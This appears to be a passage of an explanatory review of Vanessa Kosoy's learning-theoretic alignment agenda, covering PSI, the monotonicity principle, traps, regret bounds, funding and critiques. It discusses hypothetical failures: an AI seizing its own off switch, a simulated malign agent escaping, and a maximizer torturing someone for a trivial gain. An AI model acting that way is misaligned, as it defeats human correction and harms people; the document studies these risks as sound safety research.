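2. Identify the user by cause and effect. For example, the AI might start up in a room where the user can read everything it writes and a camera shows it much of what the user does. No other agent would have such a close causal loop with the AI at the start. If a hypothesis contains no such user, or more than one, discard it.
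3. Infer the user's utility function.
4. Choose the policy with the highest expected utility over all the remaining hypotheses, using the utility function of the user found in each one.

The AI considers only the user as they were before it began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants. Kosoy also describes a more elaborate version in which the possible users, each with their own beliefs, bargain over the final policy. Both versions assume a single user, and Kosoy leaves groups of users for later work. The steps define what the AI should maximize, and a practical algorithm would only have to approximate the result.

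The AI also needs some advantage over the user. If the user were a perfect agent, the AI could learn the goal exactly but couldn't pursue it any better. If the user is imperfect, mistakes about the goal could cancel out the benefit of better planning. Kosoy considered giving the AI more sensors or possible actions, but found this disappointing because the AI should also be better at thinking. Kosoy prefers to give it more computing power, and to model both the user and the AI as metacognitive agents, which learn from programs they run as well as from the outside world.

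According to Kosoy, PSI is the only proposal with an account of how to prevent malign agents from arising inside the AI's own reasoning. It also allows the AI to use plans that people don't understand, which the diary seemed to rule out.

### The argument that PSI is aligned

Kosoy defines an AI as aligned if it approximately maximizes the expected value of the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs (Criterion A). The definition uses the user's beliefs rather than more accurate ones because someone deciding whether to switch on an AI can only judge it by what they believe at the time. An AI that starts from the same beliefs and then sees more evidence will still make better decisions.

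Criterion A has two parts. Axiological alignment means having the user's goals and depends on a successful version of ADAM. Epistemic alignment means starting with the user's beliefs and should protect the AI from hypotheses like Mu's. For this, Kosoy relies on the Physicalist Agreement Conjecture, under which two IBP agents in the same universe will reach similar beliefs if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence.

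Agents like AIXI can fail to agree even under these conditions. Suppose Alice is much more influential than Bob. Someone in another universe then has more reason to simulate her point of view than his, so Alice will think it more likely that she is in a simulation than Bob will think it that he is. If they are instead IBP agents who observe each other closely, simulating Alice's point of view also requires simulating Bob. Bob's program is then running in the simulation too, so he should give a similar probability to being in one.

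The simulators might need only a crude copy of Bob. Kosoy replies that the copy must be good enough to fool Alice, and that the AI's method of detecting agents could be made to accept crude copies. Neither reply fully answers the objection, since a copy that lacks some of what the user values might still fool an AI.

The argument also assumes that the user is an IBP agent, or that the theory can be adapted to a user who isn't, and that the AI's prior is close to the user's. In a world without traps, a difference in priors would matter little, because the evidence would eventually correct it. In the real world it could lead to an irreversible mistake, though Kosoy thinks the effect may not be critical. Nobody has proved any of this. The agreement conjecture is still informal, partly because IBP has no general rule for updating beliefs. DRL had theorems, although they covered much simpler situations.

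Criterion A doesn't require corrigibility, which roughly means letting people correct the AI or switch it off. Kosoy thinks corrigibility is not a very natural concept and is therefore hard to define mathematically and to build, though some weak forms may be feasible. This leaves PSI without a separate safeguard if the AI gets the user's goals wrong. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, David Matolcsi (2023) says he doesn't want anyone to build an AI that takes charge and maximizes a utility function on the basis of so many philosophical assumptions. One reply to his article was that nobody was proposing to build one yet, and that research might eventually justify enough confidence in the assumptions.

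A more basic objection is that people don't have utility functions. Kosoy answers that people usually try to change when they learn they have behaved irrationally, which suggests that the irrationality comes from limited thinking time or random error, not from their values. Kosoy also argues that asking whether an AI is aligned presupposes that people have reasonably well-defined values. This is a good reason to start with a model in which they do, but it doesn't show that ADAM would find those values in an actual brain. Kosoy expects the developing theory, rather than philosophical argument, to settle the question.

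### The monotonicity principle

The most serious known problem with PSI came from IBP. In its original form, IBP required every agent to obey the monotonicity principle, under which running an additional computation can never count as bad. Kosoy illustrated this with an agent that cares only about its experiences of being in a red room or a green room. Having both experiences must be at least as good as having one, and having neither must be the worst outcome, however unpleasant the rooms are. For such a selfish agent, nothing can be worse than death, and for any agent that obeys the principle, nothing can be worse than the destruction of the universe.

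Most people think some lives are worse than no life. When a reader asked how IBP could describe humans if so, Kosoy's reply began with "I don't know". About a year later, every solution Kosoy knew of still required accepting some strange philosophical claim.

Matolcsi shows how the problem arises from worst-case reasoning. Suppose an AI can get a child an ice cream by creating a person and torturing them for a hundred years. In the worst case, countless copies of this torture are already going on in places the AI hasn't observed, such as the inside of quarks. If repeating an identical experience adds little to its badness, one more copy makes almost no difference. The worst case contains no hidden ice creams, because those would be good, so the child's ice cream still adds value and the AI goes ahead with the torture.

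Kosoy had suggested that an AI of this kind might not cause much suffering in practice, since it would have little reason to do so when it could use the same resources to create something good. Matolcsi strongly disagrees, and the suggestion doesn't cover cases like the ice cream, where suffering is a means to something the AI wants.

Matolcsi also concluded that the fault lies in infra-Bayesianism generally, not just its physicalist version. The reply to his article disputed this, arguing that the principle follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow anything at all to be running somewhere unseen. Kosoy's later work supports the reply, since a new version of IBP keeps the worst-case rule without the principle. Ogren wrote up this version in April 2025 and credits its mathematics to Kosoy.

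The original bridge transform always leaves open the possibility that the universe is running every computation. The new conservative bridge transform starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs no more computations than necessary. An agent can now believe that nobody is running a certain simulation of torture, and count it as a loss if somebody starts one.

Under the new transform, learning more about the world can open up a possibility that an agent had already ruled out, which should never happen. Ogren's example has a single computation with two possible answers, in a universe with only one possible physical state. An agent that knows nothing about the answer concludes that the universe isn't running the computation, while an agent that is sure of the answer concludes that it is. Ogren proposes looking for a list of properties that only one bridge transform can satisfy, which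 might produce a better definition or show that an existing one is right.

He considers the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap in IBP. Researchers still need to define a kind of regret that physicalist agents can keep low by learning, and then prove regret bounds for those agents. Without these bounds, Kosoy's approach cannot prove that PSI is aligned. *Infra-Bayesianism*, an index of articles on the online forum LessWrong, includes work from as late as December 2025, but no title after Ogren's mentions IBP, PSI or ADAM.

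## The problems left open and the pace of work

Infra-Bayesianism and IBP both leave the problem of traps to other parts of the programme. No agent can have a good regret bound on both of the two-button worlds, so researchers have to restrict the worlds they consider or settle for a different guarantee. Commenters on the 2018 agenda were already arguing about this.

### Traps

One commenter wanted Kosoy to give up on asymptotic guarantees, which say that an agent does nearly as well as possible if it lives long enough. These guarantees suit recurring problems, but not problems like nuclear war, which allow no second try. In the commenter's view, people have avoided nuclear war so far, and dealt with the CFCs that damaged the ozone layer, by thinking ahead rather than by trial and error. The commenter preferred something like AIXI, which aims only to do well on average under its prior.

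Kosoy replied that such agents are prone to "Bayesian paranoia". The dogmatic prior is an extreme case, in which an agent never lifts its left arm because it finds it plausible that doing so will send it to hell. Kosoy also wanted a definition of intelligence to explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world. The first scientists to experiment with electricity arguably didn't know enough physics to be sure they wouldn't destroy the world, and Kosoy suspected that some optimism is part of rationality.

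The commenter answered that evolution tries many priors and keeps those that work, but conceded that this doesn't explain why any simple prior works well in our universe. Kosoy tentatively suggested that the world comes in layers, and that exploring one layer teaches an agent enough to explore the next one safely. For example, people know that nuclear war is a bad idea without starting one. The commenter found this interesting but doubted that the real world is so conveniently structured, and didn't think an algorithm that relied on such a structure would be safe to run.

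Kosoy also suspected that the commenter's alternative was computationally intractable, but had no proof. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, when an environment may contain traps, even approximating the policy that is best on average is NP-hard, so probably no efficient algorithm can do it in every case. This is true even for a small number of deterministic hypotheses.

Kosoy's most ambitious response is the metacognitive agent, which can act on the outside world and also run any program and observe its output. Few programs do lasting harm, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error. It then uses what it learns to plan better in the outside world, where it may get only one chance. This partly matches the commenter's position, because in the outside world the agent just tries to approximate the best policy under its prior. The approach makes planning around traps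 more feasible, but it doesn't help an agent that faces the two buttons with no evidence about either.

In 2018, recursive self-improvement had low priority. Metacognitive agents make a form of it part of the agenda's foundations, since they can use what they learn about computations to improve their own learning algorithms. Garrabrant induction also forms beliefs about computations, but its guarantees cover only those beliefs, not success in reaching goals. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which Kosoy considers hopelessly inefficient. A metacognitive agent should instead decide for itself which programs are worth running.

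Kosoy suggests starting from an existing method for learning how an unknown machine works. The learner can run the machine on any input, or propose a description of it and get a counterexample if the description is wrong. The number of runs and proposals it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the machine. In practice nobody supplies the counterexamples, but when an agent uses its current description to make predictions, each wrong prediction is a counterexample.

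Another approach is to ask how close an efficient algorithm can come to the best policy. For many NP-hard problems, researchers have worked out the best approximation they can expect if certain conjectures are true, and Kosoy gives the unique games conjecture as an example. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of that conjecture, with a version for the proof checker Lean, as Scott Aaronson reported that month in *The Mathocalypse*. Any limit on planning that researchers derive from the conjecture will therefore be better supported, but they still have to derive one. Kosoy also didn't know whether planning with traps is harder than the problems in NP. If it is, a neat result is less likely.

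A third approach, Expanding Safety Envelope, starts with actions that the agent already knows are safe. Trying them may reveal more safe actions, which may reveal others in turn. For example, a robot that knows one room is safe might see from the doorway that the next room has no stairs. The agent's performance only has to approach that of the best policy limited to actions the agent can discover to be safe. But an agent with a rich prior can at best be fairly sure that a new action is safe. Kosoy thinks that if the agent sometimes takes risks, guaranteeing any sort of optimality is probably intractable.

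### The password problem

Regret bounds have problems even without traps. Suppose an agent enters a 20-bit password one bit at a time, earning nothing as it does so. The correct password takes it to a state where it earns 1 per step for as long as it stays, and a wrong one sends it back to the start.

There are about a million possible passwords. An agent that tries them one by one goes through half of them on average, at 20 steps each, so it needs about ten million steps. An agent that knew the password from the start would have earned a point in nearly every one of those steps.

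We might hope for a regret bound that grows polynomially with the length of the environment's shortest description and with the environment's diameter. The description length measures how much there is to learn. The diameter is the average time an informed agent needs to get from one state to another, for the slowest pair of states. Both are small here, since the description consists of the rules plus 20 bits, and anyone who knows the password can get between any two states in about 40 steps or fewer.

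If the password is instead 40 bits long, the description length and the diameter at most double, so a bound proportional to the cube of each grows at most 64-fold. If the bound is also proportional to the square root of the running time, it grows by a factor of about 93,000. But the search takes about two million times as long, and the gap widens with every extra bit. The search time eventually outgrows any other polynomial too, so no polynomial bound can hold for passwords of every length.

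Kosoy proposes treating the password as bad luck, like the fair coin that decides which button is good, rather than as something the agent should have learned. Algorithmic statistics can split a description into structure and random detail. Here the rules are the structure and the password is the detail, and a regret bound could treat the two differently. Ronca and De Giacomo, who studied a similar class of environments, instead assumed that an agent acting at random is likely to reach every state. This assumption excludes long passwords. Kosoy considers it a useful start but clearly not general enough.

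### A frugal universal prior

Both problems are easier to study with a suitable prior, which Kosoy doesn't have yet. A "frugal universal prior" would favour simple hypotheses, as AIXI's prior does, and be rich enough to describe the real world. It would also let an efficient algorithm find a nearly optimal policy for each hypothesis and, if there are no traps, learn which hypothesis is true with a good regret bound.

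These requirements are hard to meet together. The standard algorithms slow down as the number of states grows, and a world of just 100 objects with ten possible conditions each has 10^100 states. AIXI's programs can describe such a world briefly, but they may run for any length of time or never finish. According to Kosoy, simply imposing a time limit doesn't work well, perhaps because the limit is unrelated to how a program's parts fit together.

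Kosoy was looking for a more restricted language for building complex hypotheses out of simple parts. One candidate combines parts of the world that don't interact, and processes that run at different speeds. An algorithm can find the best policy for any hypothesis in this language in time polynomial in the length of the hypothesis's description. Nobody had yet proved regret bounds for it, and Kosoy wanted to add more ways of combining parts. Another candidate is string machines, which are built from diagrams used in category theory. Unrestricted string machines can express any computation, so researchers still needed to find out how much to restrict them.

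Deep learning may offer a shortcut if today's networks already learn with a prior like this. Kosoy gives this route lower priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could also make AI more powerful. The British government's AI Security Institute has since taken an interest in it too. Its research agenda, *Learning Theory*, covers how the training process and a model's built-in biases affect what the model does in new situations.

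Around the end of 2024, Kosoy added a review under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that described the search as "still very much open". Ali Cataltepe, whom Kosoy had mentored at MATS, had found what Kosoy called a rather elegant way to account for computing time in string machines. Kosoy also had preliminary results for *Ambiguous Online Learning*, a paper that came out in 2025.

### Guarantees for several agents

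Traps are worse when there are other agents, because those agents remember what was done to them, and it may be impossible to undo. Infra-Bayesianism easily handles games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player can treat the other as Murphy, and if both have suitable hypotheses, they end up at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

In other games, it isn't clear whether learning agents should end up where classical game theory predicts or cooperate more. The repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that the two outcomes may coincide. In each round, a player gains by defecting, but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose players usually choose the best strategy but sometimes choose others that are nearly as good. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the opponent's last move, loses to a permanent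 defector only in the first round, so players will try it nearly as often as defecting. It also does far better than defecting against other players who use it, so permanent defection doesn't last. Kosoy conjectured that the same holds in repeated games generally.

By the end of 2024, Kosoy thought another approach, "infra-Bayesian haggling", was the most promising. Hanna Gabor, also mentored by Kosoy at MATS, had set it out that May. Like some of Kosoy's earlier proposals, it aims to get cooperation directly from learning theory.

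### Time, people and money

In 2023 Kosoy was fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution to alignment, but found it much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time. Progress had been good for the hours people had put in, and no obstacle had cast doubt on the agenda as a whole, but most of the work still lay ahead. For example, an intermediate goal in Kosoy's plan for PSI is a model that people could conceivably build if all work on AI capabilities stopped and they had 100 years.

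Kosoy ended the report with an appeal to researchers and "See you all in 2028", with the footnote "I hope...". This was not really a forecast that the work would be finished by then, and Kosoy's later review gives no new date.

Kosoy was more definite that extra researchers would help, contrary to Soares's view. Gabor and Cataltepe's work supports this, since both were newcomers who extended the programme instead of starting their own. So does the work of Gergely Szűcs, who applied IBP to quantum mechanics and then worked on the theory of rewards that an agent can't observe. But these are only three people, and Kosoy claimed that many more would help.

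The growth that Kosoy planned had barely begun by the end of 2024. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024), a survey of the field, estimated that the programme had about three full-time researchers, one more than an estimate from a year earlier. It listed $123,000 in publicly announced funding for 2023 and 2024, compared with $1.7 million for another theoretical project that seeks to explain the behaviour of neural networks. The funders included the Survival and Flourishing Fund and ARIA, a British government research agency. These figures are rough. Arb Research, which ran the survey's 2025 edition, says its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the work.

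In her review, Kosoy similarly concluded that there were still more well-defined problems than researchers, and that competent researchers were the bottleneck. Attempts to find more included a MATS track in October 2023, video lectures a year later and, in February 2025, a call to gauge interest in a mentorship programme. The laboratory's appeal for money to hire a third researcher suggests that funding was also a constraint.

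### Where to start

More researchers would help only if the approach is sound. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, has written the most detailed outside discussion of whether it is. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* (2021), he contrasts people who start with an algorithm and try to make it safe with Kosoy, who starts with desiderata, exact conditions that would make any algorithm safe if it met them.

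One of Kosoy's desiderata is the Hippocratic principle, which says that an AI shouldn't make things worse, by the user's own standards, than if the user had carried on without it. Suppose a user has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in the next hour. The AI predicts what the user might do, draws five possible plans at random from that prediction, and picks the one that looks best. Even if it always mistakes a disastrous plan for the best one, the risk is at most about 5%, and otherwise it will probably do better than the user would have. The AI takes over only if it can show that the gain outweighs the extra risk.

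Byrnes thinks the order of work matters less than how the two camps deal with strange failures, such as an AI that seizes its own off switch. People who start with algorithms tackle these failures one by one. Kosoy's approach rules them out indirectly, since an AI that seized the switch would score badly on its objective, and a regret bound shows that the AI won't score badly. Byrnes found this suspiciously easy. Kosoy compared it with cryptography, where a proof of security covers every attack within its assumptions, so nobody has to list the attacks. Kosoy added that getting such a proof takes a lot of hard work.

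Byrnes also argues that an AI able to invent new concepts must be an agent even in its private thinking. It has to set subgoals, decide which textbook to reread and notice which of its thoughts are useful. Such an AI might conclude that controlling its off switch would help it understand its subject. Byrnes therefore expects that no one can prove a regret bound for it without dealing with such failures explicitly.

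Kosoy agreed that thinking works like this, and replied that metacognitive agents, then called "Turing RL", were an attempt to formalize it. That doesn't fully answer Byrnes, because metacognitive agents rely on the assumption that running a program is usually harmless. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* warns that an AI too sure of this might simulate a malign agent that then escapes. A proof would have to cover that case. Byrnes had low confidence in his essay and thought Kosoy should continue the work.

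### If AI does the research

In comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, LessWrong users disagreed about the agenda's value if AI systems take over alignment research. One reviewer called it underrated, arguing that people like to talk about automating alignment research but few think hard about what the automated researchers should do, and that solving Kosoy's problems might be one of their main jobs. Another liked the agenda but thought this kind of theory was overrated as a way to reduce existential risk, compared with plans that rely on automating research. A third found it very promising and wanted someone to combine it with other approaches, such as methods for supervising AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check.

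Since then, AI has solved famous open problems in theoretical computer science, including the unique games conjecture. Aaronson also reported that OpenAI had proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. According to him, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on unique games for years, said the AI proof of the unique games conjecture uses a completely new construction. This suggests that AI can do more than fill in routine steps, but neither result solves one of the agenda's own problems.

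Some of those problems look suitable for AI because Kosoy has already stated them precisely. They include whether planning with traps is harder than the problems in NP, and whether several versions of ADAM give nearly the same scores. A shortage of human mathematicians may now matter much less for questions like these.

Many of the other open problems require someone to find the right definition first, such as a kind of regret that doesn't penalize an agent for failing to guess a password. Lean can check that a theorem follows from a definition of agency, but not that the definition fits real agents. Kosoy's conjecture about utility functions was also exact, but a reader disproved it with an example about Go. People who can judge definitions may therefore remain scarce even if proofs become easy to produce. They may also have less time, because the AI progress that makes proofs easier brings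 closer the powerful systems that the theory is supposed to make safe.
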